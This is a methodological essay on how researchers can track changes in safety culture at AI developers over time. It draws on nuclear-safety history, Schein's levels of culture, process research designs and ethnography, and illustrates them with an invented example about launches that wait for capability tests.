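# How to study changes in safety culture inside AI developers over time

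## What safety culture is, and what counts as a change in it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, norms and habits that determine how an organization treats danger in its daily work. The nuclear industry took up the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and researchers have since applied it to airlines, railways, oil rigs, hospitals and space agencies. More recently, people have used it in arguments about AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies say that safety guides their decisions, while critics inside and outside them say that standards are slipping. To check either claim, a researcher has to know what would count as a change in safety culture and where to look for evidence of it.

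Outsiders learn about AI developers' safety work mainly from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI, for example, has promised to hold back any model that could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that introduced the concept. All twelve frameworks covered safeguards at deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A system card is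 the developer's own account of a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model.

### From Chernobyl to a general term

After the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting on Chernobyl in Vienna in August 1986, its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote up the results in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report traced the root cause to the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures and discipline. It did not define the term but described it fairly concretely, as training on simulators, audits to catch the complacency that routine breeds, and a constant awareness among all staff that any departure from procedure might matter.

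Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, the group defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The group added that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, which an assessor has to use to test what lies beneath, and that sound procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It expected everyone in the industry to respond to its description with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

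One weakness of the definition is that issues are to get the attention their significance warrants, and people may disagree about how significant an issue is. The anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, thought that judging significance in a particular case was the whole difficulty. An AI developer faces the same difficulty whenever one team reads an odd test result as a warning and another reads it as noise.

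The term still spread quickly. For *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) searched newspapers, magazines, law reviews and scholarly journals and found no use of it before 1980, about 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 from 2000 to 2007. She also found a press use older than INSAG's. After the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. By 2002, the IAEA (2002) called the concept a vital element of safety discussions in many industries, but there was no agreed definition. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, reviewed three decades of work and complained that the many definitions confused both academics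 and industry. Cooper is a consultant who offers his own model, but few in the field would dispute his complaint.

### Three levels

Much of the research draws on the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of a report on aviation hazards, summarizes them.

Artifacts are what a visitor can see, such as documents, office layout, how people talk to each other, and who gets rewarded or punished. A published safety framework is an artifact. Espoused values are the values an organization says it holds, as when a chief executive tells staff that safety comes before launch dates. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take for granted and would struggle to put into words. For example, people at an AI developer might share an unspoken belief that a launch should be delayed only if someone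 proves it is dangerous. Few would defend this belief in public, but because of it, most arguments about whether to wait after an ambiguous test result would end in a decision to launch.

These categories overlap. A framework document, with its version number and list of approvals, is an artifact, but the priorities stated in it are espoused values. A researcher who codes frameworks has to separate the two, because a company can rewrite its duties while keeping its professed priorities, or the reverse.

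According to Schein, assumptions form when a group's way of coping with a problem works well enough that people come to regard it as valid and teach it to newcomers as the correct way to think. A run of launches that went fine despite open questions would be enough to produce the belief about launch dates. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a similar process, the "normalization of deviance", in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing went wrong. Because assumptions are learned this way, they are the hardest level to change, and artifacts are the easiest. If a manager replaces a document in an afternoon, people will still hold the assumptions they learned over five years of launches.

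To identify assumptions, Schein recommended looking for places where conduct conflicts with professed values, then asking what drives the conduct (the passage appears in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*). At Chernobyl, the written procedure for the fatal test called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts, but the crew could reach only 200. According to INSAG-7, the 1992 report in which the IAEA's advisers reexamined the accident, the staff did not stop to think, but changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead. Their conduct may have reflected an assumption that a scheduled test takes place unless something physically prevents it. One night is not enough to establish that; it would take a series of occasions on which the plan conflicted with the safe course and staff followed the plan.

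### Three things that are easily taken for culture

Safety climate is what staff say, at one moment, about how much safety counts where they work. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Climate research grew out of social psychology and its surveys, while culture research grew out of anthropology and its fieldwork. The distinction is useful for studying change because the two can change at different speeds, although Silbey sees almost no theoretical gain in it. A round of dismissals may worsen the answers to a questionnaire within a week and leave every working assumption in place. The committee behind the National Academies chapter warned that surveys capture culture only at the surface and at one point in time. Its example was the aviation safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which in 2023 sent each employee twenty questions that took under eight minutes to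 answer. From the replies, officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up. That finding describes climate and doesn't show whether a report from an inspector ever changes a decision.

Written rules are not culture either. In its second review of Chernobyl, the IAEA concluded that many of the requirements of a safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations" in the Soviet Union, but that nobody enforced them. Sociologists call a lasting gap between official rules and actual conduct "decoupling". Teams also often keep up careful habits that no policy requires.

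Researchers also cannot infer a developer's safety culture from the safety of its product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the AI industry has failed to learn from older disasters, describes a model that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers worried explicitly about bias, but they used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money goes to Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill those patients were. A careless company can also avoid accidents for years through luck. The paper argues more broadly that accidents can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as specified. A model's good scores on safety benchmarks therefore describe one component and provide little evidence about the organization that decides where and how fast to deploy it.

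### Something a company has, or what it is

Researchers have argued for decades over whether culture is something an organization has or a way of looking at the organization itself. The answer determines what a study of culture would examine.

On the "has" view, safety culture is a feature that managers can assess and improve, like a maintenance programme. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) quotes an early statement of this view from 1989, in which Barry Turner and colleagues wanted to identify what makes a good safety culture and how managers could bring it about. In the best-known version, the psychologist James Reason divided a good safety culture into four parts: people report errors, they expect fair treatment when they do, the organization can adapt, and it learns. Regulators widely adopted this approach because an inspector can check whether a reporting system exists.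 Its defenders can also point to the National Academies committee's example of Alcoa, an aluminium company that achieved a strong record in both safety and profit under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. But Alcoa is one company under one unusual chief executive, and its record does not show what its workers came to take for granted.

On the "is" view, culture is the medium through which people at work, including managers, make sense of everything, including the safety programme. Silbey sorts the literature into three conceptions of culture: an attitude that causes behaviour, something engineers can build into an organization, and something that emerges from practice and stays indeterminate. She rejects the first two because they leave out power, conflict and rival interests, which she thinks research should examine. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016), who cite the safety researchers Frank Guldenmund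 and Stian Antonsen along with Silbey, add that analysis loses rigour when it narrows culture to the part that concerns safety. The launch-date belief supports their point, because it is about deadlines and who must prove what, and a questionnaire on safety attitudes could miss it. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson et al., 2014) goes furthest and treats safety culture as an object produced by the talk of accident prevention.

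Kroll and colleagues bring this dispute to AI. They caution against treating a safety culture as one more component to install, and borrow from Silbey the complaint that engineers think of culture as an operating system. In their account, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not carry them out. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. Whether that decision stands depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss. They support this with experiments on team decisions in which researchers assigned someone to play devil's advocate. This had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or when colleagues saw it as a formality. They also concede that some kinds of team training improve safety. Their evidence on AI companies is thin and comes from press reports and public testimony, so the warning rests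 on analogy with reactors, aircraft and banks. The analogy is a good one here because the argument does not depend on the technology.

Researchers do not have to pick a side in advance. Both camps agree that managers can alter artifacts and slogans, but they disagree about whether assumptions change as a result. A researcher can investigate this by recording the date of an intervention, then observing what people do in the next dozen conflicts between safety and schedule. A definition that counts the intervention itself as the change in culture would spoil the study.

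### Does "bad culture" explain anything?

An older and blunter objection is that "bad safety culture" merely relabels an accident after it has happened. On this view, investigators blame a plant explosion on poor culture when their only evidence of poor culture is the explosion itself.

INSAG's record gives this some support. In 1986 the group relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. By 1992 much of that account had been discredited. The crew had supposedly broken a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but the IAEA now reported that no such ban had existed. The crew had switched off the emergency core cooling system, but with the chief engineer's special approval, and INSAG believed that this had not affected the accident. It still took the episode as a sign of "a poor level of safety culture". The group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's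 design, but it kept its verdict on culture and extended it to the designers and regulators. This should make readers uneasy, because the group had lost so much of its evidence for that verdict.

A claim about safety culture can be independent of the disaster it is supposed to explain. For Chernobyl, some of the evidence predates the accident. An event at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already pointed to the dangerous physics of Chernobyl's reactor type. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant discovered that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction they were meant to stop. As far as INSAG could tell, nobody analysed either event thoroughly, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad event. An investigator could have established all of this in 1984, while the reactor was still running.

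The reply is weaker than it looks. INSAG picked out two warnings because it knew the outcome, and every complex plant produces warnings that no accident follows. Answering the objection properly would take a record of how an organization handles all its warnings, made at the time, before anyone knows which ones matter.

Silbey raises a different worry, that talk of culture shifts blame towards the people with the least authority. Her example is the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people. The inquiry's recommendations on safety culture dealt with the workforce's recruitment, training and overtime. Managers set all three, so the example is weaker than she suggests. Her criticism fits INSAG-1 much better than INSAG-7. A study of AI developers can avoid the same criticism by observing the executives who set release dates as closely as the engineers who run the tests.

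### What would count as a change

Each of Schein's levels needs its own test, because evidence that suffices at one level proves little at the next.

| Level | A change has occurred when | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | a document, team, budget or approval step differs from its earlier dated version in a way that alters who must do what | new wording for the same duties |
| Espoused values | leaders rank safety against speed or revenue differently than they did before, to a comparable audience | one interview; a speech to a new audience |
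| Underlying assumptions | staff repeatedly settle the same kind of conflict in a new way, and no longer feel any need to justify it | one unusual decision; a shift in survey scores |

Only a change in the bottom row is a change in safety culture in the strict sense. Changes in the upper rows may cause it, follow from it or have nothing to do with it. In the launch-date example, suppose a team with an ambiguous test result has to prove harm before anyone will postpone a release, and two years later the product team has to show that the release is safe. If the new expectation holds over several releases, and new staff learn it without being told, the assumption has changed, whether or not anyone revised the framework. The test is harder to apply in four other cases.

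Suppose a developer deletes a clause from its safety framework and everyone goes on working as before. The table classifies this as a change in an artifact, not in the culture. Successive versions of frameworks contain many revisions, and critics tend to read each deletion as decline. The deletion may still matter later. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, and a written clause is one form of such an agreement. Habit will sustain a practice while it takes little time or effort. When the practice becomes burdensome, an engineer who once could have pointed to the clause has to argue the case from scratch. A researcher should therefore record "no change in culture yet" and look again at the first release on which the old practice takes substantial time.

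Suppose the company dissolves a safety team and moves its members into product groups. The company may say it is spreading expertise, while critics may say it is dismantling a check. The announcement alone doesn't show who is right. The IAEA expected large nuclear organizations to keep independent internal units that scrutinize safety and report to senior management, and by that standard the change is a loss. But the existence of a safety team is weak evidence that a company heeds it. Kroll and colleagues describe the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test exposed the danger from rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Researchers therefore need to compare the team members' authority before and after a reorganization, by checking whom they report to, what information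 they receive, and whether their objections still delay anything. If objections that used to hold up a release no longer do, and nobody finds this odd, the culture has changed.

Hiring can also change a survey result without anyone changing their mind. Imagine a developer with 300 employees, 80 per cent of whom would postpone a launch over an ambiguous result. It hires 600 more, of whom 50 per cent would, and the company-wide figure drops to 60 per cent. Survey researchers call this a composition effect. It matters in a study of culture because culture belongs to the group, and a group whose majority has new habits may well act differently. Schein's assumptions are the ones that members pass on to newcomers, so researchers should compare the two groups again a year or so later. If the newcomers have moved towards 80 per cent, the veterans have passed on the old culture. If the veterans have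 moved towards 50 per cent, the newcomers' culture is replacing it. If neither group has moved, the company has two cultures, and which one shapes a release will depend on who takes part in the decision.

The last case has no counterpart in the nuclear literature. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, take over much of a developer's coding and research, and some of the unwritten norms that engineers used to follow are now written into the agents' instructions. An engineer who noticed something strange in a training run might once have stopped it and called a colleague. If the agent that now watches the run is instructed to log anomalies and continue, the company handles danger differently even though no employee's beliefs have changed.

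In Schein's scheme, the norm has moved from the level that is hardest to change to the easiest. Instructions are artifacts, and someone can edit them in a minute. Unlike most artifacts, they immediately affect every agent that runs on them, so the usual caution that documents are weak evidence of conduct applies much less here. The IAEA's worry about mechanical practice also applies in a new form, because an agent may complete every check on its list while nobody exercises the judgement the checks were meant to support.

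Saying that the agents have a culture would stretch the word, and a study doesn't need the claim. The assumptions worth following are still people's assumptions about who may edit the agents' instructions, whether anyone reviews the edits, how often someone reads the logs, and what a manager does when an agent flags a problem the night before a release. If assumptions form through coping with problems, then over time engineers who no longer watch training runs will also fail to develop the instinct to stop one. A researcher would want every dated version of the agents' instructions and some access to the staff who write them. These sources would still not fully explain what an agent does, because part of its behavior comes from training and doesn't appear in any instruction.

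## Research designs that follow a process instead of comparing snapshots

To see an underlying assumption change, a researcher has to trace how each decision in a series affected the next. Organization scholars have worked on ways to do this since the 1980s, mostly in start-ups, factories and merging firms. Many of them build on Lawrence Mohr's 1982 distinction between two kinds of explanation.

### Variance and process explanations

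A variance explanation relates one quantity, X, to another, Y. For example, the more rivals a developer has, the fewer tests it finishes before a launch. *Qualitative approaches for studying innovation as process* (Garud, Berends and Tuertscher, 2018) quotes Mohr's strict version, in which X is both necessary and sufficient for Y. A process explanation relates events. For example, a rival launched, so the head of product asked for an exception, and at the next launch nobody thought to ask for one. Mohr defined a process as "a series of occurrences in a sequence over time" that explains how something comes about. No single event in the series is enough to produce the outcome, because later events can still lead to a different one.

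Van de Ven and Engleman (2004), in *Event- and outcome-driven explanations of entrepreneurship*, illustrate the difference with two studies of young companies. Schoonhoven and colleagues compared American semiconductor ventures and found that those with lower monthly spending, more competitors and a Silicon Valley location, among other attributes, tended to ship their first product sooner. Gersick followed one start-up through monthly interviews and board meetings and found that it changed strategy either at set dates or when a particular event occurred. These two kinds of pacing conflict at an AI developer whenever it has announced a launch date but has not finished its tests.

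The two kinds of explanation treat order differently. Garud and colleagues use the example of malaria, which a mosquito can pass on only if it picks up the parasite before it bites someone. An ordinary regression model gives the same result whichever cause came first. Van de Ven and Engleman cite research on group decisions, which found that groups that began with solutions later defined the problem to fit them, while groups that began with the problem considered more options. A developer that sets a launch date before planning its tests may likewise plan only the tests that fit the schedule. On a checklist, it would look the same as a developer that planned the tests first.

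A variance model, unlike a process model, requires a variable to mean the same thing at every measurement. Suppose "tests finished" refers one year to nine tests that specialists ran by hand over two weeks, and the next year to an automated set that runs overnight. A researcher who records "finished" both times will report stability and miss the change.

Van de Ven and Engleman think that variance research, which asks what causes or follows from something, and process research, which asks how it unfolds, are each incomplete without the other. *Reconciling Variance and Process Strategies for Studying Information System Development* argues that researchers can use both in the same project as long as they keep the two forms distinct. There are too few AI developers for most statistical comparisons between companies, but one company may make dozens of launch decisions.

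Process researchers also have to be careful not to fit events to the story they expect. Van de Ven and Poole (1995) sorted theories of organizational change into four families, in which organizations mature through stages, pursue goals, change through conflict, or evolve as some practices survive and others die out. They warned that any one theory gives only a partial account. If a developer introduces a formal sign-off for launches, a researcher who expects companies to mature will see a sign of maturity, while one who looks for conflict will see a victory for the testing team. It is safer to record who did what, and when, before choosing between these interpretations.

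### What two snapshots leave out

In this hypothetical example, staff at an AI developer share an unwritten norm that they don't launch a model until they have finished testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher visits every January. The table shows the events of one year.

| Date | What happens | Does the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|
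| 15 January, year 1 | The researcher visits | Yes |
| 10 March | A launch slips by nine days because two tests are unfinished; nobody objects | Yes |
| 6 May | A rival releases a competing model | Yes |
| 20 May | The head of product obtains an exception "for this release only" and launches with two of nine tests unfinished | Suspended |
| 8 July | The company launches another model with three of nine tests unfinished; nobody asks for an exception | Suspended |
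| 2 September | A late test finds that July's model gives more help with a dangerous task than anyone expected; the company restricts it | Suspended |
| 20 September | The company postpones a launch until the tests are finished; from now on the head of testing signs off every release | Restored |
| 15 January, year 2 | The researcher visits again | Yes |

A researcher who visits a company twice can miss a change that happens between the visits. For example, the company might stop making launches wait for safety tests for four months, and release two models without finishing its checks. If the norm is back in place by the second visit, people will truthfully say both times that launches wait for the tests, and the researcher could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

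The restored norm also differs from the old one. In March nobody had to defend waiting, which suggests a shared assumption in Schein's sense. After September, launches wait because someone has to sign. Staff may take the norm for granted again, or they may only be complying with a rule, and the January answers are the same in both cases.

Counting launches instead of asking about them would help somewhat. The company waited for the tests before two of the four launches, so the researcher would know that the norm had not held all year. But the count would be the same if the company had waited before every other launch, which would suggest a different explanation, perhaps two product teams with different habits.

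Snapshots that do differ are hard to interpret too. If 90 per cent of launches waited in one year and 60 per cent in the next, the cause could be a single exception that became a precedent, a gradual drift, a reorganization, or a stricter definition of "finished". A manager who wanted to reverse the decline would need a different response to each. Political scientists have had a similar problem. According to *Process Analytics in Political Science*, the main theories of international relations failed to anticipate the peaceful end of the Cold War, partly because they described a changing world in static terms.

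Researchers still mostly take snapshots, because they are cheaper and researchers are trained to prefer them. Van de Ven and Engleman report a count of 291 empirical studies of entrepreneurship published between 1989 and 1999. Of these, 233 looked at a single point in time, another 39 were case studies that reconstructed the past from interviews, and only eight analysed events as they happened.

### Five ways to record the same year

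The next table shows what a researcher would have in hand by the second January under five different designs.

| Design | What the researcher would have |
|---|---|
| Real-time fieldwork | Notes on the meeting in May, with who asked, who hesitated and which argument won, and on a meeting in July at which nobody raised the subject |
| Retrospective interviews | A story that centres on the bad test result in September, in which May was a one-off and July may not appear at all |
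| Panel, which surveys the same people each January | Two sets of very similar answers, with a few individuals less sure than before |
| Repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample each January | Two very similar percentages |
| Dated event sequence | Four launches in order (waited, did not wait, did not wait, waited), with the date on which each test ended |

Of the five designs, only fieldwork is likely to catch the most telling moment of the year, in July, when no one asked for an exception. Nobody wrote this down, and only an observer who knew the norm would have noticed it. Such an observer also needs technical knowledge. Langley, Smallman and colleagues, in *Process Studies of Change in Organization and Management* (2013), describe how Bruns spent six months learning the practices of cancer biology laboratories before she began 18 months of fieldwork on collaboration between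 scientists. Someone studying launches would similarly have to learn what a capability test involves and which unfinished tests matter.

The main weakness of fieldwork is that the observer affects the people observed. A product head who knows that a researcher is taking notes may ask for fewer exceptions, or may ask for them in a private message. A long stay helps because people find it hard to keep up a performance for months. The researcher can also compare launches during the fieldwork with records of earlier launches. If exceptions disappear in the week the observer arrives, the observer's presence may be the cause. Observers may also come to share their hosts' views. Langley and colleagues point to teams that pair an insider with an outsider, so that one knows the setting and the other keeps some distance.

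Interviews about the past are much cheaper and can cover years in which no researcher was present. But knowing how things turned out can distort what people remember. Vaast (2002), in *A Dual Methodology to Address Central Challenges in IS Research*, names the usual faults in her own retrospective cases, in which informants leave things out, rationalize after the fact, and are vague about what came first. After September, the head of testing may sincerely but wrongly remember objecting in May. Starting from the bad outcome adds a selection problem. Van de Ven and Engleman cite Howard Aldrich's warning that an explanation built backward from an outcome tends to rest on cases chosen because they had that outcome. INSAG had this problem when, after Chernobyl, it picked out earlier warnings.

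One remedy is to ask about every launch in a period, including the uneventful ones. Another is to show people documents from the time while interviewing them. Garud and colleagues describe a study of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, in which researchers used meeting minutes, emails and personal notes to follow twenty years of technical disputes. The scientists had written these records without knowing which side would turn out to be right. Software companies have plenty of similar material in chat channels and approval systems, though researchers need permission to read it.

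Neither a panel survey nor a repeated cross-section collects data in the months between waves. A panel can show whether particular people changed their minds, but it loses those who resign, who may be the people most bothered by what happened in May. With a repeated cross-section, researchers cannot tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because the staff changed. The simplest improvement is to ask staff a few questions after each launch, which is more helpful than asking them in January how much the launch rules have shifted over the year. Garud and colleagues give a similar example, a survey item on how "bumpy" an innovation process was. They cite a name for the mistake, the "fallacy of reification", which means treating a process as if it were a thing with a measurable amount.

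A dated event sequence is the easiest of the five for someone else to check. Garud and Van de Ven used one to study the early cochlear implant industry. They placed events on parallel tracks, such as product development, regulatory approval and market acceptance, and looked for events on one track that affected another. Companies announced better devices before they were available, so buyers waited, which hurt sales of existing devices. For the invented developer, the tracks could be launches, tests, staff changes and rivals' releases, and the researcher could check whether exceptions tend to follow a rival's release.

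The difficulty is deciding what counts as an event. Aldrich observed that most events have no obvious consequences, so researchers need a theory beforehand of which kinds to record. They should also write the coding rules before they start and have two people apply them separately. Public records are another problem, because companies announce launches but seldom announce that they have held one back. Outsiders will therefore see violations of the norm more easily than compliance, and may think the norm is weaker than it is.

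An event list also leaves out how people understood the events. Garud and colleagues describe a study of a car manufacturer's attempt to add information services to its vehicles. Some employees saw departures from the normal development routine as necessary, while others saw them as sloppy work. Similarly, the head of product might have seen the exception in May as a sensible adjustment, while a test engineer saw it as the end of the rule. The record should include both views, because the engineer's view may lead her to stop asking for more time.

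### Pettigrew's rules, and Leonard-Barton's pairing

Andrew Pettigrew drew working rules for long-term fieldwork from his study of Imperial Chemical Industries and set them out in *Contextualist Research and the Study of Organizational Change Processes* (1985). He collected interviews, documents and observations from the company's head office and four divisions. He followed events as they happened from 1976 and reconstructed the years from 1960 to 1975 afterwards. His paper *Longitudinal Field Research on Change* (1990) covers the practical problems of such work, including how to handle time, choose sites, decide how involved to become, and settle what the research will produce and for whom.

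Pettigrew's first rule is to describe the process before explaining it, and to be clear about when and why it begins and ends. The researcher then looks for variation, in this case between launches where the developer waited and launches where it did not. The researcher next examines the context, both inside the organization (the budget, the reporting lines) and outside it (rivals, regulators, the economy). Pettigrew insisted that listing background conditions isn't enough and that the researcher has to show how people used them. The rival's release in May belongs in the explanation only if somebody brought it up to get the exception, or if other evidence shows that it influenced the decision. Finally, the researcher has to choose how to judge the outcome. September counts as a recovery if the criterion is the number of finished tests, but it may not if the criterion is whether staff would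 have waited without a signature.

He also noticed that the period a study covers affects its findings. Researchers who concentrate on the present tend to see change, while those who stay longer and look further back tend to see continuity. This matters for studies of AI developers because outsiders usually become interested after a resignation or a scandal. Researchers who start then will probably find a company in upheaval, but if they go back five years, they may find that the company suspended the same norm before every major launch.

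Pettigrew worked as a consultant to ICI for much of this time and reported some of his findings to the company. This gave him close contact with its senior people, but it also made him a participant in the events he was studying. If a researcher's interim report leads an AI developer to introduce a sign-off, later observations will partly reflect the researcher's own influence. Researchers can address this by entering the report in the event sequence with its date and comparing the launches before and after it.

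A single long study describes only one place, so Leonard-Barton (1990), in *A Dual Methodology for Case Studies*, combined a three-year study in real time with nine retrospective cases of the same phenomenon. The retrospective cases suggested patterns, and the real-time study let her observe closely how they developed. She argued that this combination makes it more likely that a study measures what it is meant to measure, that its causal claims hold for the case, and that they hold elsewhere.

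Vaast applied the method to company intranets. She began with ten retrospective cases, then observed one of those organizations three days a week for six months. Afterward she returned to the first ten with new questions and added four more to check her conclusions. The early interviews had shown that employees used only two intranet sites, the company's main one and their own group's. While observing a computing department, she saw that employees ignored the other sites partly because those belonged to "them", and this led her to reinterpret the earlier cases. The live case also revealed power struggles over a planned merger. Her knowledge of other firms got her into the department, and her time there made the remaining firms more willing to talk.

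At an AI developer, the live case could be one product team over a year, and the retrospective cases could be nine earlier launches by other teams or companies. This design would be demanding for the researcher. Vaast had about 150 interviews and was still analysing them more than a year after she finished collecting data. She also had to play two roles, as a visitor who depended on what people chose to tell her and as a participant in daily work.

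### From field notes to an explanation

A year of fieldwork can produce thousands of pages that the researcher still has to turn into an argument. In a 1999 article, Ann Langley compared seven strategies for doing this. A researcher can write a detailed narrative, which stays close to what happened but is hard to generalize, or code events and count them, which makes comparison easier but loses much of the context. One of the studies that Langley and colleagues discuss coded 344 events in a failing product development project. A researcher can also interpret the same events through several competing theories, build categories upward from the notes (known as grounded theory), or draw the events on a chart, as in the cochlear implant study. A sixth strategy treats whole histories as units and compares them.

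Langley's remaining strategy, temporal bracketing, suits the study of norms particularly well. The researcher divides a history into periods at visible breaks in continuity, then compares the periods as if they were separate cases. The strategy would apply to the invented developer as follows.

1. List the events with their dates and sources, including those that seem unimportant. If AI agents manage part of the release process, edits to their instructions belong on the list.
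2. Decide what counts as a break. Here it could be a launch that staff handled differently from the one before, as far as unfinished tests are concerned.
3. Mark the periods. Period A runs from January to 19 May, when launches wait. In period B, from 20 May to 19 September, they do not. Period C begins on 20 September, when they wait and someone has to sign.
4. Ask the same questions of each period. Who had to justify their position? In A it would have been anyone who wanted to launch early, and by July it was nobody. In C, a product team has to satisfy the head of testing.
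5. Trace what each period left to the next. The exception in May gave the July team an example to follow. July's launch produced the test result that led to the sign-off.
6. Look for the same mechanism in another period. Suppose that a rival again releases first in March of year 2. The head of testing permits one late test, with a deadline and a named person responsible, and the next launch waits for every test.

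The last step, in March of year 2, makes the explanation more precise by showing that an exception under competitive pressure need not destroy the norm. After period B, a researcher might have concluded that it does. Only the later exception had a deadline and a person responsible for it, so the revised explanation is that exceptions become the default when nobody has to close them. This could still be wrong, because everyone still clearly remembered September's bad result the following March, and that alone may have kept people careful. A further exception two years later, after memories had faded, would be a better test.

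Langley and colleagues describe a real study with a similar structure. Lok and de Rond spent the 2007 season with the Cambridge University Boat Club and compared five successive incidents in which people broke the club's rules and then repaired the damage. Members contained small breaches by ignoring or tolerating them, or by reinforcing the rule. In more serious cases they made exceptions, reversed decisions or imposed discipline. The club had kept its institutions going through constant repair, which suggests that researchers should not treat every breach as decline. The comparison with AI developers is limited, partly because the club's members found out fairly quickly whether they had won the race, while a developer may never learn what a skipped test would have shown.

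Langley and colleagues argue that the sample size of a process study is the number of observations over time, not the number of organizations. Pant, who writes about research in emerging markets, recommends bracketing for similar reasons where access is difficult. This is encouraging for researchers who can gain access to only one AI developer. But four launches under one chief executive are not independent, and no number of launches at one company can show what another company would do.

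Bracketing also makes it easy for researchers to draw boundaries where their story needs them, usually without meaning to. To guard against this, a researcher can ask a colleague who hasn't heard the story to mark the breaks separately, and can check whether the conclusion still holds if a boundary moves by one launch. Many published studies are less careful. In *Tracing Ideas From Langley (1999)*, Lerman, Mmbaga and Smith (2022) examined 176 articles that used Langley's ideas and found that many mentioned them only in passing or distorted them.

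### Unit, interval, start and end

The choice of unit determines what a study can find. A company-wide figure can hide two teams with opposite habits. Studying a single team gives a closer view, but managers may dissolve it halfway through the study. Following a cohort, a group of people who joined at about the same time, shows what newcomers learn. People hired in June would have seen the July launch go ahead without the tests and might reasonably have taken that as normal. The September sign-off would then look to them like a new rule, while colleagues who had been there longer would see it as the return of an old one. The best unit for studying this norm is probably the launch decision, with a record of the team and cohorts involved. Launch decisions continue through reorganizations and are fairly easy to compare, but a study of them would miss launches that nobody proposed because everyone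 knew the tests wouldn't be ready.

The right interval between visits depends on how quickly the norm can change. If a suspension lasts *d* months and visits are *T* months apart, with *d* shorter than *T*, the chance that a visit falls within the suspension is *d*/*T*, provided that their timing is unrelated. Yearly visits have a one in three chance of catching a four-month suspension, and half-yearly visits have a two in three chance. Quarterly visits always catch it at least once, but usually only once, which isn't enough to show how it began or ended. Visits on fixed dates can also miss launches, which are the only times a norm about launches can be observed. In the invented year, a researcher who attended four launch decisions would have learned more than one who came on the first of every month. Attending decisions requires the researcher to be available at short notice and the company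 to say when a decision is coming.

A study should start before the event of interest, which is difficult when nobody knows what the event will be. Researchers can begin during an ordinary period and wait, or they can combine live observation with a reconstruction of earlier years, as Pettigrew did at ICI. At an AI developer, the reconstruction should cover at least a few launches that nobody remembers as special, because they show what was normal. Researchers who arrive after a crisis can still do useful work, but they learn about the earlier norm largely from people who have lived through the crisis.

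It is hard to decide when to end a study of a process, because a process has no natural end. Langley and colleagues suggest treating outcomes as way stations. In the invented history, researchers who stopped in August would report that the norm had collapsed, while those who stopped in October would report that it had recovered. Researchers should set a stopping rule in advance, for example to continue until six launches in a row have gone the same way, at least two of them under real pressure to hurry. Without the requirement about pressure, they may mistake a quiet period for a restored norm.

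## What ethnographers learned inside hazardous organizations

Ethnographers study a group by spending a long time among its members, watching them work and asking them to explain what they do. Since the 1980s, a few have done this in organizations where a mistake can kill many people, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. Researchers who can't be present sometimes use the documents and testimony insiders left to reconstruct how they understood their work, a method called historical ethnography. Both methods can uncover assumptions that staff would never think to mention, but both depend on who grants access to the workplace or the records, and why.

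### Aboard aircraft carriers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, and leave so little time to correct errors, that serious accidents will happen however well people run them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began high-reliability research after noticing that a few organizations running such technologies hardly ever seemed to fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the three the group chose to study: the power grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

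The Navy let the researchers aboard, and they thank it in the article as a "gracious host". They followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea, under four captains in all. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third ship. The researchers say only that they spent "considerable time" aboard, but they stayed long enough to revise their first impressions.

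Ethnographers studying aircraft carriers had expected a military hierarchy that ran on orders and salutes. But even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck could stop flight operations, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong. Officers settled most of the next day's flight plan by arguing in person and by phone, and seldom needed a direct order from above.

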